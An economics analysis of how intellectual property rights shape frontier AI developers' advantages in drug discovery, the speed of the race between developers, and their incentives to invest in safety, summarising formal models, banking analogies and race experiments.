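Leading AI developers have begun to look for drugs themselves. According to Ellis-Taitt's *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (2026), Anthropic bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio in April 2026 for a reported $400 million in stock, and in July bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on rare diseases. Anthropic reports in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) that its own programmes include work on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company owned mainly by Alphabet, raised $5 billion in November.

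These companies can use a model before anyone else can, and American patents go to whoever files first. Suppose that a new model makes a set of discoveries possible. The developer's own scientists find each one at a rate *h* a month, and all outsiders together at a rate *H* once they get the model. If the developer keeps the model to itself for *m* months, it will be first to a share of the discoveries equal to

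1 − [*H*/(*h* + *H*)] e^(−*hm*).

With *h* = 5 per cent and *H* = 20 per cent, the developer gets 20 per cent of the discoveries if it releases the model at once, 31 per cent if it waits three months and 49 per cent if it waits nine. Patent law adds to the advantage of waiting. To be patentable, an invention must not be obvious to a skilled person at the time of filing, and a discovery that will be routine after the release may not be obvious before it.

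Safety rules can lengthen an AI developer's head start in biology. Anthropic loosens the restrictions on its most capable models only for approved institutions, and its own scientists presumably do not have to apply for that access.

The developer also gives something up by waiting. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), calls computing power the scarcest resource in AI. A developer that holds a model back for nine months to look for drugs loses nine months of sales, and rivals may release something as good in the meantime. While competition stays close, a head start of a few weeks or months is more likely than a longer one. If a single developer moved well ahead, it could wait longer.

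### A share of customers' discoveries

A developer could instead let customers make the discoveries and charge them a share of the proceeds. Friar wrote in January 2026 that as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery, OpenAI's income would include licensing, "IP-based agreements" and pricing based on outcomes. According to The Information, she suggested at a panel in Davos that OpenAI could take a licence to a drug discovered with its technology.

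Many readers took this to mean that OpenAI would claim a share of its users' inventions. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, replied that this was "not something we're doing today" and that any such deal would be a special agreement with a large organisation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. In February the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI might pay a drug company's AI costs in return for a royalty, but that it had no such partnerships, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). OpenAI later signed a partnership with the drug maker Novo Nordisk, and neither company answered when The Daily Upside asked about such an arrangement for *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*. OpenAI lets some large customers pay only when its AI completes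 a task, but the example in The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* is customer support, which produces no invention to share.

Under their standard terms, OpenAI and Anthropic assign to the customer whatever rights they have in a model's output, so they have no claim on inventions made with it. OpenAI warns that other users may receive similar output, and its assignment does not cover that output. The right to a patent belongs first to the human inventor, who usually works for the customer and has to assign the right to her employer.

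Joint research is riskier for the customer. If a developer's scientist helps conceive even one claim of a patent, she becomes a joint inventor, and her employer will normally own a share. In the United States, each owner can use and license the whole patent without paying the others, unless a contract says otherwise. Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2026) advises life-science companies to specify what a model's owner may keep or learn from the data the companies run through it. A developer that learned from many drug companies' failed experiments could gain an advantage without owning any of their patents.

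Royalties would suit large developers better than small ones. Suppose a drug company's use of a model costs $5 million, and the resulting candidate has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the market after eight years and then selling for $500 million a year for ten years. At the 11 per cent annual return that Grabowski uses, the developer would need about 4 per cent of sales to break even, and nine times out of ten it would receive nothing. A large developer, like a large drug company, could spread that risk over many agreements, but a small one could not wait eight years while paying for chips.

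### If invention becomes cheap

In *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, Albergotti (2026) doubts that drug companies would agree to pay royalties. AI can propose many plausible drug candidates, so no single one is worth much. Most of a drug's cost is in human trials, and the companies that can run them can choose among many candidates and many suppliers of models.

Chai Discovery, founded in 2024 with OpenAI among its investors, competes with other suppliers to sell models for designing antibodies and has no drugs of its own. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板* (2026) reports that the company signed up six drug makers in nine months with about 40 employees. One of them, GSK, picked the targets for a trial run and did all the laboratory work itself. A drug company that can buy design tools like this has little reason to give a general-purpose developer a share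 of its sales. The article also suggests that large drug makers will pay only for the strongest one or two models, so the market for such tools may also become concentrated.

Lower invention costs also help very small companies. Mithril's founder used Claude to coordinate work at 11 outside laboratories, and took a treatment from an idea to experiments in mice in under 18 months. But he then sold the company to Anthropic, which expects that human trials could start in late 2028 at the earliest. AI developers can now buy promising start-ups, as large drug companies do. Isomorphic signed a research deal with the drug maker Merck two days after raising its $5 billion, so even a rich newcomer finds it useful to work with an established drug company.

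Publishing AI results in large numbers would make later patents harder to get. An invention must be new to be patented, and a single earlier publication of the same molecule, anywhere in the world, can defeat a claim to it. The publication need not show that the molecule cures anything, as long as a skilled chemist could make it from the description. If users of open-weight models posted millions of antibody designs online, a leading developer could no longer claim those designs. Widely available models may also make it harder to show that an invention is not obvious, because a challenger can argue that any competent chemist would have asked a model and got the same answer.

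This would limit developers' ownership, but it could also discourage drug companies from testing the published molecules, since a rival could copy any that worked. Companies could still patent a new use or formulation. Even without a patent, American regulators keep generic versions of a new drug off the market for at least about five years after approval, and near-copies of a new antibody for 12 years. That protection goes to the company that gets the drug approved, regardless of whose model designed it.

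## How the number of developers and the size of the prize change the race

Racing means developing faster and less carefully than developers would choose if they acted together. Exclusive rights can reduce racing by driving out competitors, but they can also increase it by making first place more valuable, which gives each remaining developer more reason to hurry. Economists have modelled races for a prize since the 1970s, and several recent models add the possibility that the race itself causes a disaster.

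### Why rivals for one prize overspend

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical companies competing to make one invention. The more a company invests at the start, the sooner it can expect to succeed. The first to succeed takes the whole reward, much as the first to file takes a patent. When more companies compete, each spends less because it is less likely to win, but the invention still arrives sooner.

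Together the companies spend too much, because each one improves its chance of winning partly by reducing its rivals' chances. Suppose another $5 million of research would raise a company's chance of winning a $100 million prize by 10 percentage points. The company gains $10 million on average, so it spends the money. If 8 of those 10 points come from its rival, the two companies together gain only $2 million from the $5 million spent. In Loury's model, too many companies also enter the race, because each newcomer ignores how much it reduces the others' chances.

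The legal scholar Edmund Kitch argued in 1977 that a broad patent, granted early, keeps rivals from wasting effort on the same experiments. He compared it to a mining claim, which lets a prospector dig at her own pace because nobody else may dig there. The owner of a broad patent can likewise decide who develops the invention further.

Robert Merges and Richard Nelson argued in 1990 that several competing inventors usually improve a technology faster than one owner does. For example, they blamed the Wright brothers' patent lawsuits for holding back American aviation until the government pushed manufacturers to share patents in 1917. Later historians have disputed how much harm those lawsuits did.

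Kitch's argument has a gap when applied to frontier AI, because developers would race to win the broad patent instead. Merges and Nelson's reply is also weaker if AI development is dangerous. They counted slower progress as a harm, but some of the delay is a benefit if haste can cause a disaster.

The kind of right also affects how competition changes the incentive to do research. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) surveys the theory, beginning with a point made by Kenneth Arrow. Suppose a monopolist earns $60 million a year from its product, and a better one would earn $100 million. The monopolist gains $40 million a year by inventing it, while a newcomer gains $100 million. The newcomer therefore has more reason to invent, if it can then exclude everyone else.

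If rivals can invent the same thing independently, as they can under trade secrecy, each extra competitor reduces the inventor's sales and its reason to invest. Frontier developers rely mainly on secrecy. On Gilbert's account, strong patents would increase the incentive that competition gives them to do research, and so to race.

### What a month's delay costs a developer

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a race for a commercial prize in which all the competitors share a danger. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research to make its models more powerful. A catastrophe caused by any developer's model, such as a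 loss of control over it, destroys the value of all the developers. Finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it.

Gan measures danger as the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Suppose *N* identical developers are each deciding whether to take another month. If they all did, safety research would have longer to catch up, and danger would fall by an amount *V*. Each developer causes 1/*N* of the danger, so if only one delays, danger falls by *V*/*N*.

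The delay has two costs. Income that arrives a month later is worth less, by the monthly discount rate *r*. The developer also loses ground to its rivals. Let *k* measure how far the prize depends on arriving first, so that each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^*k*. Starting from an equal chance of 1/*N*, a month's delay lowers the chance of winning by about

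*k*(*N* − 1)/*N*².

To compare this loss with the others, Gan expresses it as a share of what the developer expects to be worth. Let *W* be the value of the prize and *B* the value that each developer keeps whether or not it wins. A developer then expects to be worth *B* + *W*/*N*. Multiplying the lost chance by *W* and dividing by that expected value gives *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*, where

*p* = *W*/(*W* + *NB*)

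is the prize's share of the whole industry's value. The developer accepts the delay if the reduction in danger covers both costs:

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives Gan's condition:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. If a rule slows every developer equally, nobody's chance of winning changes and the developers benefit from the whole reduction in danger. They would then accept the delay whenever *V* ≥ *r*.

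For three developers, Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent a month, *p* at 0.5 and *k* at 7.5 per cent. That value of *k* means that a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The hurdle is

3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 per cent a month,

which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

### Two, three and four developers

The table shows Gan's results for different numbers of developers and values of *k* when the prize is worth three times *B*, the value each developer keeps anyway.

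| Scenario | Hurdle, per cent a month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, *k* halved | 4.5 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three developers, *k* doubled | 15.8 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
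| Three developers under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These are scenario figures, not forecasts. Gan took the three developers, the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose *k* so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. He notes that AI researchers in surveys put the probability of catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent. The direction of the changes is more informative than their size, because a small change in the hurdle can greatly shift the research share.

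Adding developers raises both parts of the hurdle, because each one then bears a smaller share of the danger it causes and has more rivals to take the prize from. *k* and *p* affect only the part that comes from the contest. Gan estimates that the contest accounts for about 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing when the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent, and 44 per cent when it is 25 per cent. Both figures average the results of removing the two causes in either order, because the order changes the answer.

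### Losing a rival and gaining a prize

Suppose that IP drives one of the three developers out. The prize's share of industry value rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because two developers now share the rest. The hurdle becomes

2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 5.0 per cent a month,

so both remaining developers slow down.

If the same right makes the prize depend more on arriving first, *k* rises as well. The race returns to its old speed when

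0.5 + 0.6*k* = 8.25,

which gives *k* = 12.9 per cent, about 1.7 times the original 7.5 per cent. This is a modest change in what a lead is worth. With *k* at 7.5 per cent, a developer six months ahead of its only rival has a 61 per cent chance of the prize. With *k* at 12.9 per cent, it has a 68 per cent chance.

A bigger prize alone cannot cancel the benefit. Even if the prize were the industry's entire value, so that *p* = 1, the hurdle for two developers would be 8.0 per cent. But a bigger prize increases the effect of any rise in *k*. If the prize doubled relative to *B*, *p* would rise to 0.75, and *k* would need to rise by a factor of only 1.4 to restore the old hurdle.

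The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. In Gan's scenario with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the hurdle for three developers is only 1.7 per cent, and *k* would have to roughly double to offset the loss of one rival.

Gan also considers a version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of danger, instead of sharing a fixed total. Going from three developers to two then lowers the hurdle only from 8.25 to 7.5 per cent, and an 11 per cent rise in *k* is enough to restore the old speed. Even at that speed, the probability of catastrophe would be 60 per cent with two developers, compared with 75 per cent with three, because there would be one fewer source of danger.

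Nobody has measured *k* for frontier AI, but the earlier evidence suggests which rights would raise it.

| Right | Effect on the number of developers | Effect on *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in training data | Fewer, if courts require expensive licences | Little |
| Trade secrecy in methods and weights | Fewer able to follow the leader | Higher, because a lead lasts longer |
| Bans on distillation | Fewer, among followers who obey them | Higher, for the same reason |
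| Patents on inventions made with AI | Little effect | Higher, because the first to file takes the invention |

Copyright is therefore the intellectual property right most likely to slow the race, since licence fees can drive out a follower without making the leader's head start more valuable. But copyright can also raise *p* if the fees reduce the value that a losing developer keeps, because more of the industry's value then depends on winning. Patents on AI-made inventions are the most likely to speed up the race, because they reward the first developer to reach a new capability and barely reduce the number of developers.

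### What happens to the loser's chips

Gan's calculation assumes that when a developer is removed, its computing power disappears too. In practice, a failed developer's chips and staff would probably move to its rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) analyse that case by holding the industry's total resources fixed. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and divide their resources between speed and safety.

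Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms mean more danger, because each firm moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so, as Dziuda says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, "they may as well participate".

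Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but it makes the outcome safer only when there are few firms. This supports consolidation, but the effect of an IP right depends on whether it reduces the number of firms. If a right concentrates chips in two or three developers, they have enough to pursue both speed and safety. If it raises costs for a crowded field without driving anyone out, there are still too many firms for extra resources to make the outcome safer.

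The models differ on how rivals respond when one developer slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a credible commitment to safety to make competitors slow too. In Gan's model the response is partial. If one of three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of the one the common rule achieves.

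*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, players race however large the catastrophe would be, because a player that waits is hit just as hard if its rival's system fails. In Gan's model, a developer's restraint lowers the total danger, so everyone slows down when the threat is worse. Which model is closer to reality depends on whether one developer's caution makes a catastrophe less likely or only changes who causes it.

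### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

Developers also choose when to release a model they have already built. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two companies that can each release a model now, or test it privately and release it later. The company that releases first gets a larger market share, and everyone learns from its release whether the technology is safe.

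As an invented example, suppose that two companies can each release a model now or wait a year. Private testing is free and reliable, and there is an 80 per cent chance that both models are safe and a 20 per cent chance that neither is. Releasing now would lose a company $20 million on average, because it might have to pay for harm its model causes. If the models are safe, next year's market will be worth $200 million. The companies would split it equally if they released together, but a company that released a year before the other would get $140 million. Releasing first therefore gains an average of 0.8 × $40 million = $32 million, which exceeds the $20 million loss, so each company releases now. Since neither gets ahead, both end up $20 million worse off than if they had waited.

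If the early company's share were only $120 million, the gain would be $16 million and both would wait. An exclusive right that widens the gap between first and second place can therefore lead companies to rush when they would otherwise have waited, even if the number of companies and the danger of the technology stay the same.

Choi and colleagues also describe how companies can release too late. If private testing is poor and the two companies' models share the same flaws, each company can learn whether its own model is safe from the other's release. Each would rather let its rival take the risk, so both may withhold models they would have released if they had acted together. In Choi and colleagues' model, companies release too early when the technology is fairly safe, too late when it is riskier, and rightly hold back when it is riskier still. A strong first-mover advantage widens the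 range of risk in which they release too early.

### Knowing where rivals stand

Trade secrecy hides how far each developer has got. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that this can make the race safer. Each team in their model has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, and its AI causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level. When *μ* is large, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety in deciding who wins.

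The table applies their formulas with *μ* = 2 and with teams that would mind a rival's success as much as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Probability of disaster, two teams | Probability of disaster, three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because a team can use it to judge when it needs to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, so a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. When teams mind less about losing, publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each know only its own, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it is always safest if no team knows any capability, even its own.

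Adding teams usually raises the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about secrecy. It models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment and respond to each other. Safety work advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of full development speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that work. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

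If the rate of disaster is a constant *λ* whenever the leader is ahead of safety, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace when

*λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*),

and constant racing stops being an equilibrium when

*λ* > (1 − *g*)*α*.

Between these limits, each firm does whatever it expects its rival to do, either race or hold back. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so at a disaster rate of 0.9 the firms could both race or both hold back. An exclusive right that makes a firm's own progress more profitable raises *α*. If *α* rises to 3, the limits become 1 and 1.5, and the firms will no longer hold back at a disaster rate of 0.9.

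Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If rivals see a model only after its release, a firm can speed up unnoticed for a time *L* and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. With *g* = 0.5 and a delay of six months, it gains three months of full-speed development before its rival can respond. Between the two limits, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator.

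In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can speed up in response when a rival does, and fear of that response discourages either from speeding up first. Real developers make new choices with every AI model, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's case. Armstrong and colleagues' warning applies best to the final stretch of a race, when there may be no time to respond.

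### Publication as a cure for racing

Gan considers a case in which every developer publishes its capability findings at once. All of them would then work from the same frontier, and none could get ahead. One developer's research would also speed up everyone equally, so a developer that slowed down would reduce the industry's danger and delay its progress in the same proportion. Competition would therefore no longer affect the condition for delay, which becomes *V* ≥ *r*, as under a common rule.

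In Gan's three-developer scenario, publication lowers the research share from 50 per cent to 0.06 per cent. If the contest were removed but developers kept separate frontiers, the share would be 0.33 per cent, because each developer would still ignore most of the danger it caused.

This argument for weaker secrecy describes an ideal that no developer comes close to. Gan lists three ways real releases fall short. A delayed release gives the publisher a head start, private research gives it a reason to speed up again, and foreign rivals can read published findings. A developer that published alone would also give its discoveries to competitors and get nothing back, so all developers would have to be required to publish.

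Publication could also remove the money that pays for frontier models. Gan assumes that the prize stays the same size and that one developer wins it by chance. If anyone could copy a new model on the day it appeared, the prize might become too small to pay for the next training run. That would end the race too, but it would also end the useful products that come with it. Published findings would also reach people who want to misuse them, a danger Gan's model leaves out.

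Existing intellectual property rights give rivals much less than publication would. Trade secrecy hides a developer's methods, but benchmark scores show roughly how the developers rank soon after each release. A patent application normally becomes public 18 months after filing, and a granted patent stops rivals from using the method it describes. Open-weight releases come closer to publication, but they usually trail the frontier, and the weights alone do not show how to build the next model.

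### Rushed proteins

The best evidence that races lower quality comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit these structures in an archive, the Protein Data Bank, which grades each one by standard measures such as how well it fits the experimental data. The archive also records when teams collected their data, so economists can tell which teams were working on the same protein at the same time, as Clancy explains in *What's New Under the Sun*.

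In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to test a simple model. In the model, a scientist who spends longer on a structure improves it but risks being beaten to publication. Proteins with the greatest scientific potential attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them most. As predicted, structures with more potential drew more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality.

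The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. This suggests that competition caused at least part of the rush, and that the pattern doesn't arise only because important proteins are harder to solve. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

The penalty for losing a race to publish is not large. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that a team beaten to publication receives 21 per cent fewer citations than the winner, or about 44 per cent of the two papers' combined total. Scientists cut corners for an advantage of that size, so the prize in an AI race need not be winner-take-all to affect how carefully developers work.

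Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, connects these results to the worry that patents reward inventors who file first with a half-finished idea. The comparison with frontier AI is looser because other scientists can redo a poor protein structure, whereas the models above concern irreversible failures.

### Races in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play an online race game in pairs. The game built on a theoretical model that Han and colleagues published in *To regulate or not* (2019). Each player ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more straight away.

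The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of Unsafe choices. The maximum probability was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

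The payoffs help explain why the level of risk mattered so little. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If the maximum risk is 90 per cent and one of them switches to always choosing Unsafe, that player's average earnings fall to about 12 units. But against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, choosing Safe earns 5.4 units and choosing Unsafe earns 6.8. Racing is slightly better once the other player races, even when it nearly always ends in a setback. Fudenberg and Koh describe the same trap between their two limits.

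In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found that when two players were level, a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round had 80 to 90 per cent higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but the result was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Being ahead did not reduce the odds for a player who had just chosen Unsafe. The experiment does support the idea that when one developer rushes, others do too. But every game had two players and the same prize, so the experiment offers little evidence about how an intellectual property right would affect the race by reducing the number of developers or enlarging the prize.

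*Humans Are More Diverse*, a follow-up by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), did vary the number of players, but the players were seven language models in groups of two to five. The models differed widely, and unsafe choices did not rise steadily as the groups grew. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score, so their choices are poor evidence of how companies would behave. No experiment has yet tested Gan's prediction that each extra rival makes developers race harder.

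### Rivals abroad

Reducing the number of American developers leaves foreign ones in the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Most are far from the frontier, but one capable rival is enough to keep a race going.

With only one developer in the world, Gan's hurdle is just *r*, or 0.25 per cent a month, because there is no contest. A second, equal developer raises it to 5.0 per cent. If American patents and secrecy left one company at the frontier in the United States and another in China, the American company would still race, and the probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario would still be 53 per cent.

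Gan's model, however, treats developers as equals, while Chinese developers are behind. By Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning, a leader can take more care when its closest rival is further back. If the second- and third-placed American developers left the race, the leader's closest rival might be a Chinese company several months behind instead of an American one a few weeks behind. This is the best argument for reducing the number of domestic developers.

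The case is weaker if the leader uses its advantage to go faster, or if the follower takes more risks to catch up, as Fernández Domingos and Han's results tentatively suggest. The rights could also leave the wrong competitor in the race by removing companies that American courts and regulators can reach, such as Amazon, but not those they can't, such as Moonshot.

Supporters of racing argue that a country has to race if its rivals will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that the rivals' choice is not fixed, because racing makes them more likely to race too. On their view, a country that uses IP to build a national champion may push the rival it fears into racing.

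Sanctions over distillation could remove a foreign rival such as Moonshot from the frontier, but they would also raise *k* by making a lead last longer for the remaining developers. If the number of developers fell from four to three, the hurdle would drop from 10.6 to 8.3 per cent, but a rise in *k* of about 31 per cent would cancel that reduction. A fall from two developers to one would end the contest whatever the value of *k*.

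## Whether protected profits pay for safety work

Exclusive rights affect safety through profits as well as through racing. A company with secure profits can afford to run more tests, or to hold back a model that fails them, and it has more to lose from a disaster. If this is right, more careful development could justify some concentration.

Gan's model includes a version of this argument. Each developer keeps a value *B* whether or not it wins the race, and a larger *B* makes winning matter less. If *B* doubled in the three-developer scenario, the racing hurdle would fall from 8.25 to 5.75 per cent a month.

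### What a bank charter is worth

Economists have examined the argument most closely in banking. Since the 1930s the US government has insured bank deposits, and for decades it charged every bank the same rate no matter how risky its loans were. Depositors had little reason to avoid a reckless bank, because the government would repay them if the bank failed.

Suppose a bank can earn $10 million from safe loans, or take a gamble that earns $30 million half the time and otherwise bankrupts it. Because the deposit insurer bears the losses, the gamble earns the owners $15 million on average, $5 million more than safe loans. But bankruptcy would also cost them the bank's charter, the licence that lets it earn future profits. If the charter is worth $20 million, a half chance of losing it costs them $10 million on average, so safe loans are the better choice. In this example, the owners gamble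 whenever the charter is worth less than $10 million.

*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) used this reasoning to explain why deposit insurance worked well for about fifty years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Until then, limits on interest rates and on opening branches had protected American banks from competition. Keeley argued that growing competition reduced the value of bank charters, and that banks responded by making riskier loans and holding less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The working-paper version (Keeley, 1988) tested this on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that investors thought they were less likely to fail.

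In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) reviewed the later studies and called the evidence "mixed". They also described how weaker competition can make a bank's loans riskier. A bank with few competitors charges more for loans. A business that earns 14 per cent on a safe project keeps 9 points of that if it borrows at 5 per cent, but only 2 if it borrows at 12. At the higher rate, it has less to lose by switching to a riskier project.

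Later theory has not settled the matter. *Loan Market Competition and Bank Risk-Taking* argues that a bank whose borrowers become safer will move to riskier lending, and will more than offset the added safety because competition has made its charter less valuable. In the model from *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, competition makes banks lend more carefully because they are closer to failure, yet they fail more often because thin margins leave them little protection. Likewise, an AI developer under heavy competition could want to be careful but lack the money to finish its safety tests.

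Limited liability lets an AI developer take risks partly at the public's expense, as deposit insurance does for a bank. A developer cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the public would bear most of the cost of a catastrophe. A bank faces a real threat of losing its charter because a supervisor can close it if it runs short of capital, but no regulator grants or withdraws a general licence to develop frontier AI. A developer's losses after an accident would therefore depend mostly on courts, investors and customers.

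### Customers who can leave

The intellectual property rights that protect a developer's profits can also make it harder for customers to leave. The developer then has a more valuable business but would lose a smaller share of it after an accident.

As an invented example, suppose that a protected developer's business is worth $100 billion and that 5 per cent of customers would leave after a serious accident, because the alternatives are poor. A developer with close rivals has a business worth $20 billion and would lose 40 per cent of its customers. A safety measure that cuts the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points is then worth

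0.05 × 5% × $100 billion = $250 million

to the protected developer, and

0.05 × 40% × $20 billion = $400 million

to the one with rivals. If the measure costs $300 million, only the developer with rivals pays for it. If 10 per cent of the protected developer's customers would leave, the measure would be worth $500 million to it, and it would pay too. The charter-value argument therefore depends on whether an accident would still cost a protected company a large part of its business.

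Customers can currently switch between leading models fairly easily, partly because many developers copy OpenAI's request format. Trade secrecy and bans on distillation could weaken the pressure this puts on developers by leaving fewer good models to switch to. Customers are also a poor safeguard against harm to other people. A company that uses a chatbot to answer complaints will notice if it insults callers, but not if the same model helps a stranger plan a cyberattack.

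### A model of who pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out who pays for safety when one developer sells an AI model to several competing businesses. Travel agencies, for example, might use it to answer customers' questions. The model lowers their costs, but it sometimes gives bad advice, which damages their reputation or brings fines.

The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each business then negotiates a fee, decides how much training to add for its own purposes, and competes for customers. A business's cost for each unit it sells is

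*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*,

where *n* is the amount of safety data the developer collects and *k* is the amount the business adds. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, shows how well the developer's general data suits the business's particular task, and *β* shows how quickly errors fall as data grows. The term *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the extra cost of errors without additional training.

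Each business tops up the developer's work until the total reaches

(*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*)),

where *λ* is the price of a unit of data and *A* measures how much the business's profit falls when its costs rise. The table applies Tsoy's formulas with *β* = 1 and products that are moderately good substitutes for one another (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). It assumes that the developer's own work does not already exceed the businesses' target.

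| Competing businesses | Safety level they choose | Level that would maximise their joint profits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 3 | 93 | 72 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |

Competing businesses do more safety work than a cartel maximizing their joint profits would, because a company with fewer accidents wins customers from its rivals. But each business does less safety work as the number of competitors grows, because it sells less and so gains less from a safer model. These effects give some support to both sides of the debate.

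The developer receives only part of the benefit of its safety work because it has to bargain over the fee. Suppose it charges by subscription, *ρ* is 0.5, and the businesses also do some safety work of their own. A developer that gets half of the gain from each agreement then collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the whole industry, while one that gets 80 per cent collects nearly two thirds. A developer with more bargaining power therefore does more safety work, which supports the case for protected profits.

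In Tsoy's model, higher profits do not increase safety investment when they come only from a lack of rivals. In an extension with several developers, fees fall but safety investment stays the same. A rival gives each business a better alternative, which lowers the fee whether or not the developer does more safety work. The developer's incentive to invest depends on how much it earns from each improvement in safety, and rivals do not change its share of that gain. This result depends on the assumption that bargaining shares stay the same when rivals arrive.

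Rules can supply part of the missing incentive. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises total investment unless businesses already exceed it, in which case it has no effect. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, in which a weak rule can reduce safety investment. A strict minimum in Tsoy's model also lowers profits, so businesses may stop using the AI model or the developer may leave the market. Dividing existing liability between the developer and its customers changes only the fee, because the developer charges more to cover its share.

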